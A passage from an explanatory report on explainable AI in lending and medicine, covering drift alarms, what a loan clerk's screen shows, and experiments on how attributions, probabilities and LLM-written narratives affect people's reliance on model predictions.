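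Without repayment outcomes, no alarm on inputs, predictions or attributions can show whether the model has become less accurate. An alarm may go off because the bank has opened a branch near a university, even if the model predicts students' repayments well. It may also fail to go off during pure concept drift, in which the inputs don't change. In an earlier paper, also called *Explanation Shift*, Mougan, Kasneci and colleagues (2022) presented the method as a way to detect falling performance. The 2023 paper says instead that the method can't predict a loss of performance.

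Attributions can help again once the bank has outcomes for enough recent loans to train a second model. The bank can then compare that model's attributions with those of the model in use. In a simulation by Mougan Navarro, the two models' attributions differed when the relationship between the inputs and the outcome changed, even though the inputs, outcomes and predictions each kept the same distribution. Because the bank has to wait for outcomes, this comparison can't give an early warning.

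### What the clerk's screen can show

An alarm about the whole population should go first to the team that runs the model. The clerk needs to see something only if the alarm affects the application on the screen, and what to show depends on whether the score or the explanation is in doubt.

| What the bank has found | Score | Explanation | What the clerk does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations have shifted, but there are no outcomes yet | Visible, with a warning | Visible | Checks the facts behind the largest bars |
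| The fast explainer disagrees with an exact method | Visible | Hidden until exact values are ready | Waits for the reasons before sending a refusal |
| This applicant's income is outside the training range | Visible, marked as unreliable | Visible if exact | Refers the case to a credit officer |
| Recent outcomes show that the model misjudges people like her | Hidden | Hidden | Refers the case to a credit officer |

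A warning should state what has changed, for example: "Since June, many more applicants have had high utilisation. This score may be less reliable than usual for people with utilisation above 60%." A general message such as "Model drift detected" gives the clerk nothing to check.

Hiding the explanation makes sense only when the explanation itself may be wrong. If the bars are exact but the score is in doubt, hiding them would keep the clerk from seeing what the score is based on. An American lender must still give its reasons to an applicant it refuses, even if it hides them from the clerk.

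Referral works only if the credit officer can consider something besides the model's score, such as bank statements or a conversation with the applicant. The bank also needs enough officers. If it receives 1,000 applications a day, it can't refer all of them after every alarm, but it might be able to refer the 50 whose attributions differ most from the old ones. The classifier that detected the shift can identify these because it scores each application separately.

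## What decision-makers do with explanations

A clerk can like the contribution bars, understand them and follow the model more often because of them, yet make worse loan decisions. Many studies measure only one of these outcomes, and readers then assume that a good result on that one means good results on the others.

### Liking, understanding, relying and deciding

| Outcome | How the bank could measure it | What the result leaves open |
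|---|---|---|
| Liking | Ask clerks to rate or rank the displays | Whether they read the displays correctly |
| Understanding | Ask clerks what the model would do if utilisation fell to 60 | Whether they use what they know |
| Relying | Count how often clerks follow the model | Whether the model was right |
| Deciding correctly | Give clerks past applications with known outcomes and count correct decisions | Why the decisions improved or got worse |

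*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Martens and others in which people found written narratives more convincing than the underlying SHAP output in 93% of cases. The narratives also tended to improve people's measured understanding of the model's reasoning, but they made no difference to how often people agreed with the model.

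Trust is an attitude, while reliance is something an observer can count. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) review 22 experiments and point out that people may have to rely on a system they distrust, or may trust a system mainly because it agrees with them. Good decisions depend on whether people follow the model when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. Accepting wrong advice is *overreliance*, and rejecting correct advice is *underreliance*.

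Ten of the 22 studies use a finer pair of measures, which require people to decide once before they see the advice and again afterwards. Suppose a clerk does this for 100 past applications and at first disagrees with the model on 30. The model is right about 20 of these, and she switches to its answer in 12, so her *relative AI reliance* is 60%. She is right about the other 10 but keeps her answer in only 4, so her *relative self-reliance* is 40%. She ends up with 16 of the 30 right, compared with 10 if she had decided alone and 20 if she had always followed the model. A report that the model raised her accuracy would be true but would omit the six correct answers she gave up.

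### Compare the explanation with the prediction alone

An explanation always comes with a prediction, and the prediction can help by itself. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons who read 25 brain scans under three conditions. They were right 82.5% of the time without help, 87.7% with a model's prediction, and 88.5% when a heat map also showed which parts of the image influenced it. The gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant. A hospital that compared only the first and last figures would credit explainable AI with a gain of 6 percentage points, although the prediction alone accounted for 5.2 of them.

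The same question applies to Prescience, an early live system that Lundberg and colleagues published in 2018. According to the systematic review *Artificial intelligence and its clinical application in Anesthesiology*, it used standard operating-room sensors to predict a patient's risk of low blood oxygen in real time, and showed the anaesthetist the factors behind the risk. Comparing anaesthetists with and without such a system tests the warning and the reasons together.

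The review also reports a randomised trial of a warning system for low blood pressure during surgery. Patients spent a median of 8.0 minutes with low pressure with the system and 32.7 minutes under standard care. Studies of explanations rarely measure such effects on patients. But the comparison group had no warnings, so the trial can't show what explanations would add to a warning. Eight years after Prescience, Wang, Song and Wang (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models*, still describe prediction models in anaesthesia as largely unused at the bedside.

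In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of seeing a model's answer from the effect of seeing an explanation. They gave 27 master's students up to 16 visual puzzles, each a pattern with one panel missing. The students chose an answer, saw the model's answer and could revise their own, then saw an explanation and could revise again. The explanation was either a heat map or a written rationale from a language model.

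| Stage | Correct answers | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Before any help | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the prediction | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The students' answers improved when they saw the prediction, but their confidence rose only when they then saw the explanation, which did not improve their answers further. The sample was small, and the order may have reduced the explanation's effect on the answers, because students had already answered twice before they saw it and may have been reluctant to change their minds.

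A follow-up experiment avoided that problem by splitting 100 students into five groups of 20, each with a single display from the start. The group without help got 24.6% of the puzzles right. The four groups shown a prediction got between 53.5% and 60.5%, and adding a written explanation, a heat map or a list of probabilities made no significant difference. A moderate effect could easily go undetected in groups of 20, but larger studies have had similar results. Marusich and colleagues cite a 2022 meta-analysis by Schemmer and others, which found that adding an explanation to a prediction often doesn't improve decisions.

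### Separate the cases where the model is wrong

Cohen and colleagues report two rates for each display. *Agreement* is how often people choose the model's answer when it is right. *Recovery* is how often they find the right answer when the model is wrong. Together these give the overall accuracy:

> Accuracy = share of predictions that are right × agreement + share that are wrong × recovery

In the experiment with 100 students, the model got about six in ten puzzles right. The last column of the table gives calculated results for a better model, assuming people's behaviour stayed the same.

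| Display | Agreement | Recovery | Accuracy, model right 60% of the time | Accuracy, model right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and written explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% | 77.4% |
| Prediction and probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% | 72.0% |

Readers of the probabilities do better with the weaker model, and readers of the written explanation do better with the stronger one. The order changes when the model is right about 72% of the time. The differences between displays were not statistically significant, though those for recovery came close, so these rates mainly illustrate arithmetic that applies to any display. A display that encourages people to follow the model looks good while the model is accurate, but does the most harm after a shift in the data. In the table, when the model's accuracy falls from 90% to 60%, readers of the written explanation lose 20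 points and readers of the probabilities lose 12.

An experiment with only correct advice can't show whether an explanation is safe, because anything that makes people follow the advice more often raises their accuracy. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only cases in which the diagnostic advice was right, and lists this as a limitation.

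Earlier experiments that did include wrong advice gave reasons for concern. Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to accept a model's recommendation whether or not it was correct. In 2023, Jabbour and colleagues reported in the medical journal *JAMA* that a deliberately biased model misled clinicians even when explanations showed them what it had responded to.

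A stricter test is to deliberately show people false explanations. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, researchers randomly shuffled the pairs of features and contributions behind a recommended insulin dose without telling the doctors. A bank could do the same when training clerks, for example by switching the income and utilisation bars. If clerks make the same decisions with the false bars as with the true ones, the content of the bars isn't informing their decisions.

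### Persuasive text

Narratives seem a promising replacement for charts because people find them easy to read. Marusich and colleagues tested them on 320 people recruited online. Half judged whether a person earned more than a certain income, and half judged whether a student had passed a course. Everyone saw a table of facts and a prediction by GPT-4o. In each half, one group saw only these, while the other groups also read GPT-4o's explanation of its own prediction, written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Each person made 20 decisions and learned after each one whether it was right.

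None of the three styles significantly changed how often people decided correctly. But people who read the neutral text followed the model significantly more often than people who saw only the prediction. Reliance tapered off with the extreme version, perhaps because readers found it unconvincing. Marusich and colleagues had expected reliance to keep rising as the text became more persuasive.

In a further analysis, much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions, which may explain why accuracy stayed the same. Suppose a model is right about 14 of 20 cases, and a narrative leads someone to follow one more right prediction and one more wrong one. She still makes the same number of correct decisions. But her reliance has risen by 7 percentage points on the right predictions and by 17 on the wrong ones, so she has become worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones. Marusich and colleagues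 had not planned this comparison in advance, so the result is exploratory and should be confirmed in another experiment.

Two other exploratory results count against persuasive wording. About 30% of the people who saw the prediction alone or the neutral text did better than the model, compared with 23% to 24% of those who saw either persuasive style, though this difference could be due to chance. People who read the extremely persuasive text also took longer to decide, even though timing began only once the whole text was on the screen.

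GPT-4o is no longer a current model, but Marusich and colleagues had newer models write explanations from the same prompts, compared the texts, and don't expect a very different pattern. The finding about neutral text is awkward for a bank, because removing persuasive language from a narrative is sensible, but people still tend to follow the model further than its accuracy justifies.

### Explanations that people can check

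The clearest success comes from Cohen and colleagues' third experiment, which used logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. Eighty students, in four groups of 20, answered ten questions each. ChatGPT-5 provided the predictions and was again correct on about six questions in ten.

| Display | Agreement when the model is right | Recovery when it is wrong | Accuracy |
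|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| With the model's written explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| With an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| With probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Students who read the model's explanations agreed with it more often and also recovered from more of its errors. Persuasion alone would have raised agreement but lowered recovery. These students were the only group to do better than the model, but they still left more than half of its errors uncorrected.

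This is probably because a reader can check an argument about a short text against the text. A student who reads that a conclusion follows from the second sentence can look at that sentence. Vasconcelos and colleagues proposed a general version of this idea in 2023, when they found that explanations reduced overreliance if they made checking the model's answer easier than working it out from scratch. A paragraph about shapes doesn't save much work on a visual puzzle, because the reader has to translate it back into a picture. Cohen and colleagues also mention this mismatch, but they can't isolate its effect because the two tasks used different models, the explanations differed in quality, and the probabilities were more informative for the puzzles than for the logic questions.

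*Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* found a similar result when people without medical training interpreted radiology reports. On tasks where both they and the model had been wrong, seeing the model's explanation for its wrong answer moved them towards the right one. An explanation can help by exposing bad reasoning, as long as the reader has something to compare it with.

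A contribution bar gives the clerk little to compare, because it shows how the model used each entry, not whether the model was right. This may be why Raees and Papangelis list feature-based explanations under "no effect" in their summary of attempts to improve reliance. But the bar does show her which entry to verify. If it linked to the credit report, she could see within seconds whether the 70 was a typing error. None of these experiments tested such a link, but it would make the check easy in the way Vasconcelos and colleagues describe.

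### What professionals say they prefer

Professionals nevertheless like contribution charts. In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026) showed 39 nurses and physicians three kinds of explanation for each of five synthetic patients whom a neural network had flagged as likely to deteriorate. The first three rows of the table give average agreement on a scale from −2 to +2. The last row gives the number of places that changed in the clinician's list of the five most important warning signs.

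| | Attributions | Counterfactuals | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Increased my trust in the prediction" | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| "Increased my understanding of the model" | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| "I understood the explanation" | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Changes to the clinician's list | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.68 |

Attributions led on every measure. Thirty of the 39 wanted to see only the few most important features, and 18 wanted several kinds of explanation together. The last row goes beyond opinion, showing that explanations changed what clinicians paid attention to, but nobody knows whether the new lists were better than the old ones. Clinicians also had no chance to reject a false alarm, because the researchers had made the cases look high-risk and had an expert confirm that they did. The extra trust might have been a problem if some of the predictions had been wrong.

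The 15 cardiovascular staff whom Haas and colleagues interviewed had similar preferences. Twelve ranked the SHAP chart first, and eight wanted to combine explanations. One cardiologist suggested showing the chart by default, with counterfactuals a click away. Some saw the counterfactuals as a guide to treatment, but others warned that a statement like "the risk would be lower with more haemoglobin" might lead someone to order an inappropriate transfusion. This warning is more useful than the ranking because it describes a specific way a display could harm a patient.

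Preferences also depend on the kind of data. In another study from the review of medical imaging, researchers randomly assigned 118 people without medical expertise to see either counterfactual images or the output of one of two attribution methods, LIME and LRP. The counterfactual group scored higher on understanding, trust and satisfaction. The clinicians who preferred attributions were looking at tables of measurements, where a counterfactual is a row of altered numbers, which is much harder to take in than an altered picture.

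Usage records are better evidence of interest than ratings. In *Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling*, Shia, Peng and colleagues (2026) followed 156 nurses at a hospital in Taiwan for six months after software began to draw up their shifts. The nurses were subject to the scheduling decisions rather than responsible for them. Eighty-two of them opened the SHAP explanations at least once per scheduling cycle. Those who opened them more often were more satisfied (a correlation of 0.46), although satisfied nurses may be more willing to look. Average satisfaction rose from 3.2 to 4.4 out of 5, but the new system also made fewer errors and shared out night shifts more fairly, so the rise can't be credited to the explanations.

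Of the 156 nurses, 122 said that the explanations helped them understand their shifts. Shia and colleagues didn't test whether they had understood correctly, and there is reason to doubt it, because the SHAP values explained only a model that predicted each nurse's capacity for work. A separate optimiser then assigned the shifts, taking into account staffing rules, preferences and everyone else's workload. A nurse who asks "why am I on nights again?" usually wants to know why the software chose her and not a colleague, and a chart of her own predicted capacity doesn't show that. Managers nevertheless reported fewer complaints when they could show the chart. Explanations that reduce complaints without answering the nurse's question are plausible but not faithful, yet they would rate well in a satisfaction survey.

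Self-reports help identify confusing labels, missing reference ranges, displays that take too long to read and features that nobody opens, but they can't show whether people decide better. In Cohen and colleagues' puzzles, the students rated the probability display as clearer than the two kinds of explanation (4.42 out of 5, against 3.50 and 3.43), but their answers were not significantly better with it.

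### Repeated exposure

A clerk sees hundreds of scores, and learning whether one was right affects how she treats the next. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) followed this process over 30 decisions. Lay people answered science questions, and doctors chose a diagnosis based on a list of symptoms. Each person decided alone, saw a simulated assistant's advice and stated confidence, decided again, and learned the right answer. They then rated their trust in the assistant from 0 to 10.

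Both high and low trust were associated with mistakes. When the assistant was wrong and contradicted a doctor's own diagnosis, doctors with high trust switched to its answer 26% of the time, compared with 8% at lower levels of trust. When it was right and contradicted them, doctors with low trust rejected its answer 68% of the time, compared with 40% at higher levels of trust. Trust may not be the only cause, because a doctor who feels unsure of her own judgement might both report more trust and switch more often.

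Srinivasan and Thomason then varied when explanations appeared. When people saw a supporting explanation only after reporting trust of 4 or less, underreliance at those moments fell by 13% to 31% and accuracy rose by 10% to 19%. Showing the explanation every time didn't bring similar gains and made the doctors' decisions worse. They also showed *counter-explanations*, which give reasons why the assistant might be wrong, only when trust was above 8, and overreliance at those moments fell by 10% to 23%. Showing counter-explanations every time worked less well, perhaps because people stopped reading closely.

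These results call for caution because the assistant had no reasoning that an explanation could faithfully describe. A program drew its answers at random with a set level of accuracy, and GPT-4o wrote an argument for whichever answer came up. The experiment therefore measures how arguments affect readers. When a supporting explanation appeared, people also had to wait 15 seconds before they could decide, so some of the benefit may have come from the wait.

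Adjusting explanations to a user's level of trust is also difficult in practice. Srinivasan and Thomason couldn't infer trust accurately enough from people's behaviour, so a bank would have to keep asking its clerks how much they trust the system. Loan outcomes are known only months or years after each decision. A bank may choose when to show a clerk an argument against the score, but it can't adjust the reasons in a refusal letter to suit the reader's level of trust.

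### Time pressure

Every addition to the screen takes time to read. Seven of the staff Haas and colleagues interviewed complained that the counterfactual table, with its many digits, was too complex or slow for daily practice. But some remedies for overreliance work by slowing people down. In one of Srinivasan and Thomason's experiments, people with high trust had to wait 10 seconds between seeing the advice and making a final decision. The wait reduced their errors in relying on the assistant, although it gave them no new information. A message that the AI was "thinking", shown to people with low trust before the advice appeared, did not reduce these errors.

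A fraud analyst who handles 200 alerts a day would lose 33 minutes to a 10-second pause on each one. If the pause applied only to the 20% of alerts that she is most likely to accept without looking, it would take less than 7 minutes. It is uncertain whether the pause would still work under time pressure, because neither Marusich and colleagues nor Srinivasan and Thomason set a deadline for decisions. An analyst with a queue of customers waiting may read the next alert during the pause.

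### Explanations that change after an update

When the bank replaces version 7 of its model with version 8, a clerk may see a late payment at the top of a chart where she is used to seeing utilisation. Xinru Wang and Ming Yin studied such changes in *Watch Out for Updates* (CHI 2023). Changes in the explanations didn't affect how readily people adopted the model's recommendations. But they could affect how much people said they trusted the model and how satisfied they were with it, partly because the new explanations fitted better or worse with what people already believed.

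Complaints after an update, or a lack of them, are therefore a poor guide to whether the new model is better or worse. The bank has to measure the quality of decisions to find out whether they have got worse. It can spare its clerks some confusion by announcing the change on the screen with an example: "From today, a late payment lowers the score by 40 points instead of 25."

### Display choices and the evidence for them

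| Choice | Evidence from measured decisions | Evidence from preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Show the prediction | Improved accuracy for neurosurgeons and puzzle solvers | Not the subject of these surveys |
| Add attributions or a heat map | No significant gain over the prediction alone | Strong among clinicians who work with tables |
| Add probabilities | No significant gain in two experiments | Rated clearest for puzzles |
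| Add an argument that the reader can check against a text | Large gain on logic questions, in one experiment | Rated highest there too |
| Make the text persuasive | No gain, with signs of harm | Convincing to readers, but not a reason to use it |
| Show counter-arguments or force a pause when trust is high | Less overreliance in short experiments | Not tested |
| Limit the list to a few features | Not tested | 30 of 39 clinicians |
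| Offer counterfactuals on demand | Not tested | Eight of 15 cardiovascular staff wanted to combine explanations |

A bank may have good reasons to show attributions even if they don't improve accuracy, because the clerk has to answer the applicant's questions and the law may require reasons. But the bank shouldn't rely on them to catch the model's mistakes. When the model is unsure, the bank may do better to leave the decision to a person. Cohen and colleagues calculated how accurate the decisions in the puzzle experiment would have been if the software had accepted the model's answer whenever its top probability was far enough ahead of the next, and kept the student's answer otherwise. Accuracy would have been 69.5%, compared with 60.5% for the students who made every decision themselves with the same probabilities. The calculation was done after the experiment, using the students' existing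 answers, so the approach still needs a proper trial.

Most of this evidence also comes from people unlike the bank's clerks. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments, and 20 of them used novices. A bank can run its own test by randomly assigning clerks to see the score with or without bars, and giving both groups past applications with known outcomes. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in overreliance from 50% to 40%, each group has to make about 385 decisions on cases that the model gets wrong, and more if clerks differ widely. If the model errs in one case out of ten, each group needs about 3,850 cases. If the bank selects cases so that the model errs in four out of ten, as Cohen and colleagues did, each group needs only about 960. The bank can then use the formula for accuracy to estimate the result at the model's normal error rate. The estimate will be slightly off, because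 clerks who see the model fail that often will probably trust it less than they would at work.
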